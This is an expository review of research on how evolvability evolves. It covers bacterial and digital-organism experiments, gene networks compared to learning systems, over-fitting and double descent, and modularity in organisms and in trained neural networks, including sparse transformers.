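The switch evolved through many mutations. The gene and the DNA just upstream of it had collected 24 before the successful lineages expanded, and each had changed a lineage from one form to the other. Some had damaged the protein. Others had compensated by making the cell read the gene more often, until its activity was 30 times the original level. Frequent reading makes DNA more prone to errors, and in the experiment slips became more common as the gene's activity rose.

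Every step helped a cell reach the form favoured at the time, which weakens the assumption that mutations for evolvability bring no immediate benefit. The higher rate of slips began as a by-product, and competition between lineages then preserved and extended it. Lineages that inherited the first duplication were about five times as likely to survive the next transition as lineages that had switched by another mutation.

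A follow-up experiment isolated the effect of lineage selection more clearly. Barnett and colleagues started 32 lineages with one extra copy of the sequence, cut the population size thirtyfold and allowed only 24 hours for each switch. Most lineages made the first switch by losing the extra copy, and all of these failed the next switch. The lineages that had gained copies survived. Both kinds had reached the required form, but the ones with more copies could change again more easily. After ten transitions, the survivors had eight extra copies on average, and some had 16.

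Fast switching also gave lineages more time to pick up other improvements, a benefit the researchers hadn't expected. During the six-day phase, 21% of switches caused by the repeat came with at least one additional mutation, compared with 6% of other switches. In one line, two such mutations together raised the fitness of the cellulose-making form by about 40%.

*Synthetic Approaches as Empirical Tools for Testing Evolutionary Theory* takes the experiment as proof that evolvability is more than a by-product. The experiment does show that lineage selection can refine a mechanism for adapting, but it gives little idea of how often that would happen. The local switch evolved in only one of four groups, and simply breaking DNA repair was enough in two others.

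### Digital organisms without enforced extinction

In the *Pseudomonas* experiment, the researchers decided when a lineage was dead. In *Evolution takes multiple paths to evolvability when facing environmental change*, Kumawat, Lalejini and colleagues (2024) instead let lineages replace one another through ordinary competition. They also used Avida, with up to 22,500 programs in each population, and alternated two environments. The tasks that helped a program reproduce in one environment generally hindered it in the other.

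After about 30,000 generations they took the most common program from each population and made every possible version of it with one or two mutations, which came to more than three million mutants for each program. They then counted how many of these mutants suited the other environment perfectly. The typical (median) results for 20 populations in each condition were:

| Environment | Mutants suited to the other environment |
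|---|---|
| Constant | 1 |
| Switching every 300 generations or so | 4,556 |
| Switching every 30 generations or so | about 45,800 |
| Changing at random every 30 generations or so | 16 |

Kumawat and colleagues suggest that lineages in the regularly switching environment settled near boundaries on the fitness landscape, where a small mutation can change one form into the other. Descendants of these lineages could take over quickly when the environment changed, but lineages failed to keep up when it switched every three generations.

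Mutation rates also evolved differently in constant and switching environments. Starting from one mutation per thousand instructions copied, the rate fell more than a hundredfold in a constant environment, much as Clune and colleagues would have predicted, but it barely fell when the environment switched every 30 generations. This doesn't show that selection finds the best rate, though, because populations that started at one mutation per ten thousand instructions only about doubled their rate. Selection seems to have preserved a high rate more successfully than it raised a low one.

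These programs faced conditions that favoured evolvability. They reproduced asexually, it was hard for one program to do well in both environments, and no program could sense which environment it was in. An organism that can sense a change may be able to adjust without waiting for a mutation.

### How common are these conditions in nature?

Barnett and colleagues concede that their regime was contrived and that such strict selection on lineages is probably limited in nature. The best natural candidates for it are pathogens. Immune systems repeatedly come to recognise them, a few cells often start each new infection, and lineages that fail to change die out. Many pathogenic bacteria have contingency loci, which are highly mutable stretches of DNA in genes that affect how the cell interacts with its surroundings. The repeat in *pflu0185* works the same way.

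The bacterium that causes Lyme disease, *Borrelia burgdorferi*, stores a set of unexpressed DNA "cassettes" and copies pieces of them into an active gene. This changes a protein that the immune system could otherwise recognise, and more varied cassettes allow larger changes. In *Natural Selection Promotes Antigenic Evolvability*, Graves, Ros and colleagues (2013) treat selection for variety among the cassettes as direct evidence of selection for evolvability, because an unexpressed cassette matters only through the variants it later helps to produce. Paul Sniegowski co-wrote the paper, and his 2006 paper with Murphy is a standard source for the sceptical case.

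Similar systems have evolved independently in many other bacteria and in the parasites that cause malaria and sleeping sickness, according to *Meta-analysis of the Vmp-like sequences of Lyme disease Borrelia*. They are particularly common in organisms that cause long infections, where we would expect recurring challenges and the loss of whole lineages.

Yeast is a less certain case. Some strains carry [PSI+], a misfolded protein that passes from cell to cell and sometimes causes the cell to read past the normal end of a gene, exposing hidden genetic variation. Partridge and Barton (2000), in *Natural Selection*, asked whether [PSI+] had evolved to make yeast more adaptable. *What is an evolutionary capacitor?* points out that [PSI+] is rare in wild yeast and probably harmful most of the time, but argues that selection could favour such a switch for the same reason it can favour bet-hedging,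 in which a genotype produces a few offspring suited to unusual conditions.

Suppose every microbe leaves two offspring per season, and a rare bad season kills all the ordinary ones. A genotype that makes only ordinary offspring multiplies 512-fold over nine good seasons and then disappears in the first bad one. A bet-hedging genotype makes 1% of its offspring in a form that survives only bad seasons. It multiplies about 468-fold over the same nine seasons, but after the bad season it still has around nine descendants for each founder.

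The case for lineage selection is much weaker for large animals and plants, because sexual reproduction tends to separate a gene that raises evolvability from the useful mutations it helped produce. Barnett and colleagues still think biologists underrate lineage selection, especially where a few individuals start new populations and have to generate variation again.

### Does this count as foresight?

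A 2025 press release from the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology, *Insights into Evolutionary Dynamics*, describes the result of the *Pseudomonas* experiment as "adaptation with foresight". Jeffrey Barrick, who worked on the *E. coli* replays, told Science News that evolution "has no foresight" (*In evolution, last really can be first*).

Much of this disagreement is about the word. The repeat sequence does make a useful mutation more likely before the cells need it, and Barnett and colleagues write that mutation "appears to anticipate" the next environment. But the cells don't detect an approaching change and mutate in response. Slips occur all the time, even when the other form would do badly, just as Luria and Delbrück's bacteria could become resistant to a virus before they were exposed to it. Past selection has changed which mutations are common, but the timing of each one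 is still random.

"Memory" is therefore a better description than "foresight". It also fits the digital experiment, where programs that evolved under random changes had almost no store of suitable mutants, even though their environment changed as often as the regular one. Kumawat and colleagues also gave the evolved programs 127 entirely new tasks. Programs with a large store of mutants suited to the old environments adapted no faster than other programs with the same mutation rate.

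## How past environments prepare a population for new ones

Kumawat and colleagues' digital organisms kept a store of mutants suited to two old environments, but these mutants did not help with new tasks. This resembles memorisation in machine learning. New tasks require generalisation, the ability to do well on cases outside the training data.

Watson and Szathmáry (2016), in *How Can Evolution Learn?*, argue that evolution may be able to generalise as learning systems do. They draw on work showing that selection changes the interactions between genes much as a simple learning rule changes the connections between neurons. If so, a population could be ready for a new environment without foresight, as long as that environment resembles past ones in the right way. Kounios, Clune and colleagues (2016), in *Resolving the paradox of evolvability with learning theory*, likewise compare evolvability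 in evolution to generalisation in learning.

### Selection on gene interactions as a learning rule

Many genes make proteins that turn other genes up or down. Biologists call the set of these influences a gene regulatory network. Models usually represent each influence as a number, positive if one gene raises another's activity and negative if it lowers it.

Without such connections, a lineage can't store much about its past. Kounios and colleagues point out that if each gene controls exactly one trait, selection in each new environment overwrites what it built in the last one. The only record left is the current phenotype, which is at best an average of what past environments favoured. Connections can also record which traits go together, and that information can survive when the traits change.

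The learning rule is Hebb's rule, often summarised as "neurons that fire together wire together". It strengthens a connection when the two neurons it joins are active at the same time. A short calculation shows why selection would treat genes similarly. Let each trait range from −1 (absent) to +1 (present), and let $s_i$ be the value of trait *i* that the environment favours. Suppose the trait develops from its own gene's direct effect, $g_i$, plus an influence from trait *j*:

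$$p_i = g_i + b_{ij}\,p_j$$

Fitness rises with the match between trait *i* and the environment, $s_i p_i$. If a mutation raises the connection $b_{ij}$ slightly, the match changes in proportion to $s_i p_j$. Once trait *j* is close to its favoured value, that product is about $s_i s_j$, which is +1 if the environment favours both traits or neither, and −1 if it favours one without the other. Mutations push the connection up or down at random, but selection keeps the ones that move it in the direction of $s_i s_j$, which is the same direction Hebb's rule moves it.

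Evolution can work like learning even though mutations are blind. *Evolutionary Connectionism* notes that a network can learn by changing connections at random and keeping the changes that improve its output. *The Evolution of Phenotypic Correlations and "Developmental Memory"* (Watson, Wagner and colleagues, 2014) applied the idea to whole networks of genes. The evolved networks could recreate several phenotypes that selection had favoured at different times, much as some neural networks can recall several stored patterns.

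### Facilitated variation

The biologists Marc Kirschner and John Gerhart had already argued that organisms tend to vary in potentially useful directions, a tendency they called facilitated variation. According to *Animal models and conserved processes*, their explanation is that complex organisms share a set of old processes, and that new traits can arise when mutations change how an organism regulates these processes. This takes fewer mutations than building a trait from scratch.

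*Facilitated Variation* (Parter, Kashtan and Alon, 2008) gives the example of a growing limb. A change in the concentration of a growth hormone at one spot in the embryo can change the limb's shape. Existing mechanisms then grow the bone, muscle, blood vessels and nerves, so the hormone doesn't need to carry instructions for building them.

To learn how short-sighted selection could produce organisms like this, Parter and colleagues evolved small logic circuits in a computer. Each circuit took four yes-or-no inputs and gave one answer. One goal was to answer yes if the first two inputs differed or the last two differed. In some populations, the goal changed every 20 generations to a related one, such as answering yes if the first two inputs were *the same* or the last two differed. Other populations had a single goal for all 100,000 generations.

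Circuits that had evolved under changing goals could usually switch back to a familiar goal with one or two mutations, often within a single generation. Circuits that had evolved under a single goal took about a dozen times as many generations to reach the same goals. Because familiar goals only test memory, Parter and colleagues also tried 20 goals that contained one logical operation new to the circuits. In direct competition, the circuits with a history of changing goals took over in about 70% of runs. When the new goal was a random function that shared no structure with the earlier goals, neither kind had an advantage.

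They repeated the experiment with simulated RNA molecules, which had to fold into target shapes. A history of changing targets helped the molecules reach new combinations of familiar parts, but it made no significant difference when one of the parts was new.

The circuits also lost their advantage easily. When Parter and colleagues held the goal constant and added a slight penalty for large circuits, facilitated variation declined within a few tens of generations. The adaptable circuits generally used more components than the current goal required, and selection removed the extra ones.

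### Three targets out of eight

Kouvaris and colleagues used a gene network to study when evolution generalises and when it only memorises. Their simulated organism resembles an insect with four body parts, such as antennae and front wings. Each part has four traits, and only two of the sixteen possible combinations of those traits are useful, one for having the part and one for lacking it. With two useful states per part, there are sixteen body plans. Kouvaris and colleagues used a class of eight and left out their exact opposites.

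The network evolved towards only three of these eight, with the target switching every *K* generations. At each step the program mutated the genotype and kept the mutant only if it was fitter in the current environment. It tracked one genotype at a time, so there was no selection between competing lineages of the kind that shaped Barnett and colleagues' bacteria. Afterwards, Kouvaris and colleagues started the evolved network from 5,000 random states and recorded which body plans it developed.

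The outcome after 24 million generations depended on how often the target had switched:

| Generations between switches (*K*) | Body plans that development produced |
|---|---|
| 2 | One compromise, which matched none of the three targets |
| 40,000 | All three targets and, less often, three new members of the class |
| 2 million | The first two targets |
| 4 million | The first target only |

The compromise was a kind of majority vote, so it had front wings, for instance, if two of the three targets did. At the other extreme, a network that spent millions of generations on one target became too rigid to learn the others. Training a neural network with too low or too high a learning rate causes similar problems.

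Intermediate switching rates worked best and led to body plans that selection had never favoured. But development still produced the three old targets much more often than these new plans, and no switching rate produced every body plan in the class.

#### Over-fitting over evolutionary time

To see why, Kouvaris and colleagues fixed *K* at 20,000 and tracked two errors for nine million generations. The training error measured how far the mix of body plans was from the three past targets, and the test error measured how far it was from all eight. Both errors fell at first, but then the test error began to rise while the training error kept falling.

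This is over-fitting, in which a learner gets better at its training examples by memorising their accidental details and so gets worse at new cases. In the gene network, any mutation that made development hit the current target more reliably was immediately beneficial, and losing body plans that might be useful later did no harm at the time.

Kouvaris and colleagues tried the biological equivalents of three standard machine-learning remedies for over-fitting. They added random noise to the targets, penalised strong connections, and applied a penalty that favours fewer connections.

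| Added condition | What happened to the test error | Did development produce the whole class? |
|---|---|---|
| None | Fell, then rose | No |
| Noisy targets | Fell, then rose more slowly | No |
| Penalty on strong connections | Fell, then stayed level | No |
| Penalty favouring fewer connections | Fell to zero | Yes |

They also tested evolvability directly by freezing each network's connections and counting the generations it took to reach each of the eight targets. Networks that had evolved with noise or with the penalty on strong connections adapted faster than those with neither, and the sparse networks improved most. Without the pressure for fewer connections, networks did not reach at least one target.

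#### Why fewer connections helped

Sparse networks do better partly because three targets are too few to show that different body parts vary independently. Within a body part, the useful traits always go together in the same way, so all three targets change a connection between them in the same direction, and the products $s_i s_j$ add up to +3 or −3. Traits in different body parts are independent across the full class, so their products add up to zero over all eight targets. But with only three targets, even the most balanced set leaves a total of +1 or −1, so the network acquires weak connections between unrelated parts.

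The network has to lose those weak connections so that each body part can vary without affecting the others. The penalty on strong connections is proportional to $b^2$, so weakening a connection from 0.02 to 0.01 reduces the penalty by only 0.0003 units. The other penalty is proportional to the absolute value of $b$, so the same change reduces it by 0.01 units. The first penalty therefore has little effect on weak connections, while the second can remove them.

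The penalty would fail if antennae and front wings had appeared together in all three targets. The connection between them would then be as strong as the connections within each part, so the penalty would affect an accidental association the same way as a real one. Penalty strengths from 0.15 to 0.35 all gave a test error of zero, but at 0.4 the network learned nothing.

Parter and colleagues' penalty on large circuits destroyed adaptability, while Kouvaris and colleagues' penalty on connections improved it, probably because Kouvaris and colleagues kept switching the target. When the goal never changes, the solution with the lowest penalty doesn't need to keep anything for other goals, but when it does change, a network with a low penalty has to reuse what the goals have in common.

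### Do larger regulatory networks generalise better?

Frank (2026), in *Generalization as the great leap in evolvability*, uses a more recent idea from machine learning to reach an apparently opposite conclusion. Frank predicts that organisms with larger and more complex regulatory networks generalise better, so yeast should do better than bacteria, and multicellular organisms better than single cells. The article is theoretical and reports no new data.

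The argument starts from double descent, a pattern in which a model's error on new data first falls, then rises, then falls again as the model grows. Suppose ten noisy measurements lie roughly along a straight line. A straight line has two adjustable numbers, or parameters. It misses most of the points slightly but predicts new ones well. A curve with ten parameters can pass through every point, but only one such curve does, and it may swing wildly between them. The error on new data peaks at this size, called the interpolation threshold, where the model has just enough parameters to fit the data exactly.

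With a thousand parameters, countless curves pass through all ten points, and some are nearly straight. If the training method tends to find one of those, predictions improve again. Frank gives two further reasons for this second descent. Spare parameters help a model separate real patterns from noise, and they spread out any remaining error instead of concentrating it where the training data varied least. Li and Goldenfeld (2026), in *Broken Ergodicity and the Violation of the Fluctuation-Dissipation Theorem Lead to Generalization*, argue that existing theories don't fully explain what happens at or beyond the threshold.

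Frank treats regulatory connections as the parameters, past environments as the training data, and new environments as the test data. A similar curve can appear as a large model keeps training, so Frank also predicts that recently evolved circuits will be brittle and older ones more general.

Double descent is real, but it doesn't mean that bigger models always generalise better. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) traces it back at least three decades before the recent interest and notes that it also occurs in linear models. In *Double Descent and Overparameterization in Particle Physics Data* (2025), how well models generalised depended on the task and the dataset. *Evaluating Double Descent in Machine Learning* (2025) describes a more basic criticism, that the curve may be an artefact of plotting two different kinds of complexity along one axis.

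*Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (Jeffares and van der Schaar, 2025) raises the objection that matters most for biology. They point out that the rise in the middle of the curve should disappear when training includes suitable penalties on complexity or stops early, and that studies of how language models improve with size generally don't find it. Larger models can still be better without that rise, so Frank's main prediction could still hold. His prediction about young, brittle circuits is more doubtful because it depends on the rise. Frank answers that biology penalises complexity less than classical statistics does, and so should show the whole curve.

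Kouvaris and colleagues assume that connections reduce fitness, citing the burden that making regulatory proteins places on *E. coli*. Their results also cast some doubt on the idea that size alone produces generalisation. A network with *N* traits has *N*² possible connections, while three targets contain only 3*N* trait values. By that simple count, the network had far more parameters than data, yet without a penalty on connections it over-fitted and showed no second descent in nine million generations. Frank describes the study in one sentence and doesn't discuss this result.

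The two positions may be compatible. Kouvaris and colleagues compared penalties, not network sizes, and a large network could offer many possible connections while using only a few. An experiment that varied network size and the penalty on connections separately would help settle the question. Comparing yeast with bacteria would be much less informative because they differ in so many other ways.

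### How far the match with learning goes

A World Economic Forum article, *Could evolution be smarter than we thought?* (2016), summarises the theory as "gene networks evolve like neural networks learn", which is a fair description of the models. In Kouvaris and colleagues' version, one genotype represents the whole population, every mutation either takes over or disappears before the next arises, and connections change much more slowly than the genes' direct effects. *How to fit in* objects that earlier models borrowed assumptions from artificial neural networks that don't suit real genes, whose products, for example, can't have negative concentrations. With more realistic assumptions, its simulated cells could still sometimes respond correctly to conditions they had never encountered.

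Kounios and colleagues show that the environment doesn't need neatly separate parts. They evolved a network of 100 genes on a fitness landscape with many peaks. When each gene controlled one trait, evolution got stuck on lower peaks in all 1,000 attempts. With a highly evolved network, it reached one of the highest peaks from all 1,000 random starting points. The lower peaks had features in common with the highest ones because the same interactions between traits had produced them all. The network had evolved on that same landscape, so the result is evidence that it could find new solutions to a problem it had already faced, but doesn't show that it could cope with a new problem.

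Selection in these models favours a better fit to the present environment and sometimes a network with fewer or weaker connections. It does not favour evolvability itself, so readiness for new environments is a by-product. This by-product is more predictable than those in Nelson and Masel's model because learning theory gives conditions under which it should appear. Selection may not be essential. *Evolution by natural induction* (2025) argues that some biological networks can learn and generalise without it, and *Evolutionary Connectionism* makes a similar point about a set of springs that slowly deform under stress.

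Evidence from real organisms is thinner, and some of it concerns only the memory of old forms. *Developmental bias as a cause and consequence of adaptive radiation and divergence* describes how researchers induced an ancestral "supersoldier" caste in several species of *Pheidole* ants in the laboratory. The ants had apparently kept the developmental programme for this caste for 45 to 60 million years without using it.

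Generalisation also requires new environments to share some structure with old ones. Parter and colleagues think this is common in nature, because organisms always have to find food, avoid predators and reproduce, even though the details change. Their theory predicts that lineages in constant conditions will lose facilitated variation, which biologists could test by comparing these lineages with relatives from changing environments.

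## Modularity in organisms and in trained networks

In Kouvaris and colleagues' model, development could produce every body plan in the class only after the gene network had lost its weak connections between unrelated body parts. This organisation, with many connections within each part and few between parts, is called modularity. Limbs, organs and many signalling pathways inside cells are modules.

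### A score for modularity

The standard score, *Q*, measures how far a network's links fall inside groups more often than chance would predict:

$$Q = \sum_m \left[ \frac{l_m}{L} - \left(\frac{d_m}{2L}\right)^2 \right]$$

Here *L* is the number of links in the network, $l_m$ is the number inside group *m*, and $d_m$ is the number of link ends attached to that group's nodes. The squared term is the share of links that would fall inside the group if the ends were joined at random.

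Two triangles joined by a single link form a network with 7 links and therefore 14 link ends. If each triangle is a group, each has 3 internal links and 7 link ends, so *Q* = 2 × (3/7 − (7/14)²) = 0.36. Moving one of the two joining nodes into the other triangle's group lowers *Q* to 0.12. A network's score is the highest *Q* that any grouping gives, which here is 0.36.

Raw *Q* tends to be higher in sparse networks, even those without real modules, because chance alone creates clumps in them. Espinosa-Soto (2018), in *On the role of sparseness in the evolution of modularity*, generated thousands of random ten-node networks with no real modules. The average *Q* was 0.28 for networks with 20 links and 0.14 for those with 50. To correct for this, many researchers rescale *Q* so that comparable random networks score about 0 and the maximum is 1.

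### Why modules should help, and when they may not

In a modular organism, a mutation that changes one part mostly leaves the others unchanged. Espinosa-Soto cites Darwin's finches, in which separate sets of genes for beak length and beak width may have helped a wide range of beaks to evolve. Without such separation, selection on one trait changes others too, as it does with protein and oil in soybeans.

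But a gene that affects only one trait adds variation to only that trait. Hansen (2003), in *Is modularity necessary for evolvability?*, pointed out that this loss of variation can outweigh the benefit of less interference between traits. Suppose 20 genes affect two traits, and each gene adds one unit of variance to every trait it affects. If ten genes affect only the first trait and ten only the second, each trait has an additive variance of 10, and selection can use all of it while the other trait stays fixed.

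If all 20 genes affect both traits, each trait has a variance of 20. Suppose 15 genes push the traits in the same direction and five push them in opposite directions. The genetic correlation is then 0.5, and the conditional evolvability is 20 × (1 − 0.5²) = 15. The tangled arrangement is 50% more evolvable than the modular one, and it remains more evolvable until the correlation reaches about 0.71.

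Altenberg adds that modularity is useful only insofar as it makes the ways an organism tends to vary match the changes selection favours. If selection favours a larger animal with the same proportions, a gene that enlarges the whole body is more useful than separate genes for each leg.

### Goals that change but share parts

Simulated evolution usually produces non-modular networks. Kashtan, Mayo and colleagues (2009) write in *An Analytically Solvable Model for Rapid Evolution of Modular Structure* that non-modular solutions far outnumber modular ones and are usually slightly more efficient.

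In 2005 Nadav Kashtan and Uri Alon proposed that modules evolve when the goal keeps changing but always combines the same sub-goals, which they called modularly varying goals. Their logic circuits, like those in Parter and colleagues' later experiments, compared the two inputs in each of two pairs. Every 20 generations, the rule for combining the two answers switched between "and" and "or". A typical circuit evolved under a constant goal had ten gates and no clear modules. One evolved under the alternating goals had eleven gates in three modules. Two modules made the comparisons and the third combined the results, so only the third had to change when the goal did.

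The 2009 model is a version of this idea simple enough to solve by hand. An organism turns two inputs into two outputs, each a weighted sum of the inputs. For the first output, let *a* be the weight on the first input and *b* the weight on the second. In a modular organism, each output uses only its own input, so *b* is zero. Fitness falls with the squared error in the outputs and with a small penalty, ε times the square of each weight.

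Under goal 1, inputs of (1, 1) should give outputs of (1, 1). The first output is right whenever *a* + *b* = 1. The modular solution, *a* = 1 and *b* = 0, has a penalty of ε. Setting both weights to ½ reduces the penalty to ε × (¼ + ¼) = ε/2, so a constant goal favours the non-modular solution.

Under goal 2, inputs of (1, −1) should give outputs of (1, −1), so the first output is right whenever *a* − *b* = 1. The solution with the smallest weights is again non-modular, with *a* = ½ and *b* = −½. But only *a* = 1 and *b* = 0 satisfies both goals. If the goal alternates, the weights move towards that solution, and by the same reasoning the second output comes to depend only on the second input.

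Alternating between goals also speeds up evolution. Kashtan and colleagues let the weights change in the direction of increasing fitness, at a rate proportional to the slope. Under goal 1, the sum *a* + *b* quickly approaches 1, because errors in it reduce fitness sharply. The difference *a* − *b* doesn't affect the output, so only the tiny penalty moves it, at a rate of 2ε. With ε = 0.01, its remaining distance to its final value takes about 50 units of time to shrink to a third. Under goal 2, the difference changes quickly and the sum slowly. When the two goals alternate rapidly, both the sum and the difference settle about a hundred times faster than the slower one does under a single goal.

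If the goals stop alternating and goal 1 stays in place, *b* slowly returns towards ½ and the modularity disappears. Larger versions of the model behave the same way as long as the goals share a modular structure. Two random goals usually have no common solution, so the weights hover between them and satisfy neither. If two goals share a non-modular solution, the weights converge on it just as fast.

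Kashtan and colleagues describe the modular structure as selected for its ability to adapt. That description doesn't fit the simplest case, where one set of weights solves both goals perfectly and has no competitors. It fits better when the goals need slightly different modules, because the weights then have to change slightly each time the goal switches.

*Extinctions in Heterogeneous Environments and the Evolution of Modularity* (Kashtan, Parter and colleagues, 2009) reports a case where competition between lineages does matter. Local populations of circuits occupied four places with different goals built from the same sub-goals. When one local population died out every 100 generations and immigrants competed for the empty place, normalised modularity reached 0.40, compared with 0.16 without extinctions. The modular circuits needed about one extra gate, but they adapted quickly to a vacated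 place, mainly by recombining modules from different neighbours.

However, varying goals do not reliably increase modularity. Ellefsen, Mouret and Clune (2015) note in *Neural Modularity Helps Organisms Evolve to Learn New Skills* that the effect appears only at certain rates of change and fails in some types of network. *Antagonistic Coevolution Drives Whack-a-Mole Sensitivity in Gene Regulatory Networks* describes one such failure in a gene-network model of hosts and parasites. The favoured pattern of gene activity alternated, but modularity did not increase for any combination of parameters.

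Goals also don't have to change for modules to evolve. In *Specialization Can Drive the Evolution of Modularity*, Espinosa-Soto and Wagner (2010) selected simulated networks of ten genes for one activity pattern, then for that pattern and a second one together. The networks had to produce each pattern from different starting conditions, much as the same genes do different things in different organs. Half the genes had to switch states between the two patterns, and the rest had to stay the same. Modularity rose in most of the 200 populations and, in a longer experiment, stayed high for at least 10,000 generations. It did not rise when every gene had to switch, because there were then no separate groups of genes that could interfere with each other.

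### A cost for every connection

In *The evolutionary origins of modularity*, Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013) tested whether modules could arise as a by-product of selection against connections. Connections take substantial resources to build and maintain, at least in brains, so selection may remove them. This explanation needs neither changing goals nor selection for evolvability.

Their networks took patterns on an eight-pixel "retina" as input and had to output whether the left and right halves both contained an object. In one condition, selection favoured only correct answers. In the other, it also favoured shorter total wiring, although wiring length affected only about a quarter of selection decisions. Each condition had 50 runs of 25,000 generations, with 1,000 networks per generation.

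| Median result, unless stated otherwise | Performance only | Performance and connection cost |
|---|---|---|
| Raw *Q* | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Correct answers | 98% | 100% |
| Runs with left and right inputs in separate modules | 0% | 56% |
| Generations to adapt from "both sides" to "either side" | 65 | 3 |
| Generations to adapt from "either side" to "both sides" | 222.5 | 12 |

For the adaptation tests, Clune and colleagues used only networks that already performed perfectly, so the networks with a connection cost did not start out performing better. Basing the cost on the number of connections worked as well as basing it on wiring length. Making mutations delete connections more often than they added them did not produce modules.

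Some of the difference in *Q* may come from sparseness alone, since these are raw scores. Sparseness would not explain why the modules matched the two halves of the problem, or why the networks adapted much faster. In Espinosa-Soto's own simulations of gene networks, sparseness was neither necessary nor sufficient for modularity, but it strengthened the effect of selection for several activity patterns.

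The type of penalty also matters, as it did for Kouvaris and colleagues. In the two-input model, a penalty on the number of connections would favour using only one weight, even under a constant goal. But it would not determine which input to use, because either one is enough to meet goal 1.

Ellefsen and colleagues extended the experiment to networks that learn during their lifetimes. The networks had to learn which foods were poisonous in alternating summers and winters. Those that had evolved with a penalty on connections learned faster and forgot less about one season's foods during the other.

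### Bacteria as a natural test

If changing environments produce modules, bacteria from variable habitats should have more modular metabolisms. Parter, Kashtan and Alon (2007), in *Environmental variability and modularity of bacterial metabolic networks*, ranked 117 species by how variable their habitats are, from those that live only with a host to those that live in soil. They represented each species' metabolism as a network with substances as nodes and reactions as links. Modularity correlated with habitat variability at 0.63, but the correlation fell to 0.24 after they controlled for network size.

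*E. coli*, which moves between its host and the outside world, has separate pathways for making histidine and purines. In *Buchnera*, a relative that lives inside aphids, these pathways have partly merged. This looks like the loss of modularity that the models predict when the goal stays constant.

The general pattern disappeared when Takemoto (2013), in *Does Habitat Variability Really Promote Metabolic Network Modularity?*, repeated the analysis on 115 of the species with updated data. The correlation between habitat variability and modularity was 0.31 with an older reaction database but −0.03 with an updated one. Takemoto suspects that the update added links between substances already in the networks of species from variable habitats, which blurred their modules, while species living in hosts more often gained whole new pathways. The habitat ranking was also crude, and only three of the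 original species represented soil. The hypothesis may still be right, but these networks no longer support it.

### Clusters in trained networks

A trained network can be modular in its wiring, with strong connections concentrated inside groups of neurons. It can also be modular in function, with different neurons doing different jobs. *Clustering units in neural networks* (2022) warns that *Q* measures a property of graphs, so a high *Q* doesn't necessarily mean that a network's parts work like an engineer's modules.

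The evidence for modular wiring in trained networks is mixed. For *Pruned Neural Networks are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), researchers trained small image classifiers, removed weak connections and divided the remaining neurons into groups. They then compared how cleanly each network divided with how cleanly 320 copies with shuffled weights did. Every network trained on pictures of clothing divided more cleanly than all its copies. So did two-thirds of those trained on handwritten digits, but only one in ten of those trained on small colour photographs. Half of the photograph networks divided less cleanly than all their copies.

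*Clusterability in Neural Networks* (2021), a follow-up that included larger networks, found that trained networks were typically more clustered than untrained ones, and often more clustered than shuffled ones. So training can concentrate connections within clusters, but the 2020 paper describes its networks as "rather monolithic".

Functional modules are easier to find, including in language models. In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) examined 46 tasks involving language, formal reasoning, social reasoning and physical reasoning. Tasks tended to share neurons in the models when they use the same network in the human brain, and to use different neurons otherwise.

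The boundaries between modules depend partly on the method. *Discovering Decoupled Functional Modules in Large Language Models* (2026) divides a model's neurons into however many groups the researcher requests. One of the ten groups in one division handled programming, and it split into more specialised groups when the number was raised to twenty. Language and translation often formed a hub between the other groups.

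Engineers can also encourage functional modules. A mixture-of-experts model contains many subnetworks, called experts, and uses only a few for each token. *EMO* (2026) made tokens from the same document share a pool of experts. The experts then specialised by subject rather than by superficial features of the text, and a small subset still worked without the rest.

None of this shows what happens when the weights change. Neurons that are active only for arithmetic could still have many weights that ruin arithmetic if training changes them slightly. The more relevant test of adaptability under further training is to change weights and see which behaviours change together.

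### One skull, two networks

Kumar, Clune and colleagues ran this test in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025), using networks that each draw a single picture. The original networks came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred images. Each was a small network that took a pixel's position and returned its colour. A visitor chose parents from 15 images, and the software mutated their networks to make the next generation.

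One lineage led to a picture of a skull. Kumar and colleagues rearranged the skull network into regular layers, replaced its weights with random ones and trained it by SGD to draw the same picture. The two pictures were effectively identical, but the networks produced them differently. In the evolved network, left-right symmetry appeared in the early layers, and later neurons added the eyes, nose and mouth. The trained network had no symmetrical pattern until its final layer.

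Kumar and colleagues then varied one weight at a time. In the evolved network, changing some weights opened the skull's mouth or closed one eye but left the skull recognisable. In the trained network, changes to the weights produced meaningless distortions.

They call the trained network's organisation a *fractured entangled representation*. It is fractured because it stores one idea, such as the shape shared by both sides of the face, in separate pieces, and entangled because changing one feature also disturbs unrelated ones. They hypothesise that conventional training towards a fixed objective tends to produce such representations, including in large models, and that these representations make further learning harder.

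The skull is a clear demonstration, but it is weak evidence about language models. Kumar and colleagues analyse only three Picbreeder images in depth. The trained network also had only one picture to match, which is a constant goal. The biological models predict that networks will be tangled under a constant goal, whether evolution or gradient descent finds them. An earlier experiment cited in the paper supports this reading. When the Picbreeder algorithm evolved networks towards a target image without human choices, they became more bloated than the originals.

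The evolved network's history also helped. Its ancestors' images were symmetrical before they looked like faces, and visitors kept breeding images whose variants interested them. This was in effect lineage selection for networks that varied in meaningful ways.

For language models, the evidence is indirect. GPT-3, released in 2020, could add pencils, pens and erasers but failed on the same sum with chickens, ducks and geese. GPT-4 got both right. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4 may have unified its counting methods or may just have learned more separate cases. The overlapping neurons that Han and colleagues found suggest at least some reuse, but two tasks can use the same neurons in different ways. Kumar and colleagues suggest training one network on two, four or many more skulls to see whether it discovers symmetry, which would test the hypothesis much more directly.

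### Training with most weights at zero

The closest counterpart to a connection cost is training that forces most weights to be zero. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained small transformers this way on Python code (*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, 2025). After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in each part of the network and set the rest to zero. They gradually reduced the number they kept until about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero in the sparsest models.

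They then looked for the smallest circuit, or set of connected components, that could perform each of 20 simple tasks. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with the same loss. One circuit determines whether quoted text in code should close with a single or a double quotation mark. One of its neurons detects an opening quotation mark, another identifies its type, and an attention step copies that information to the end of the text. Removing everything outside such a circuit left performance on its task intact, while removing the circuit made performance much worse.

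A small circuit is not necessarily an isolated module. The main components of the quotation-mark circuit had 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the task used only nine of them. A circuit for counting nested brackets had six main components with 283 outside connections. The experiments measured circuit size rather than adaptability, so they don't show whether sparse transformers learn new tasks faster, as Clune and colleagues' evolved networks did.

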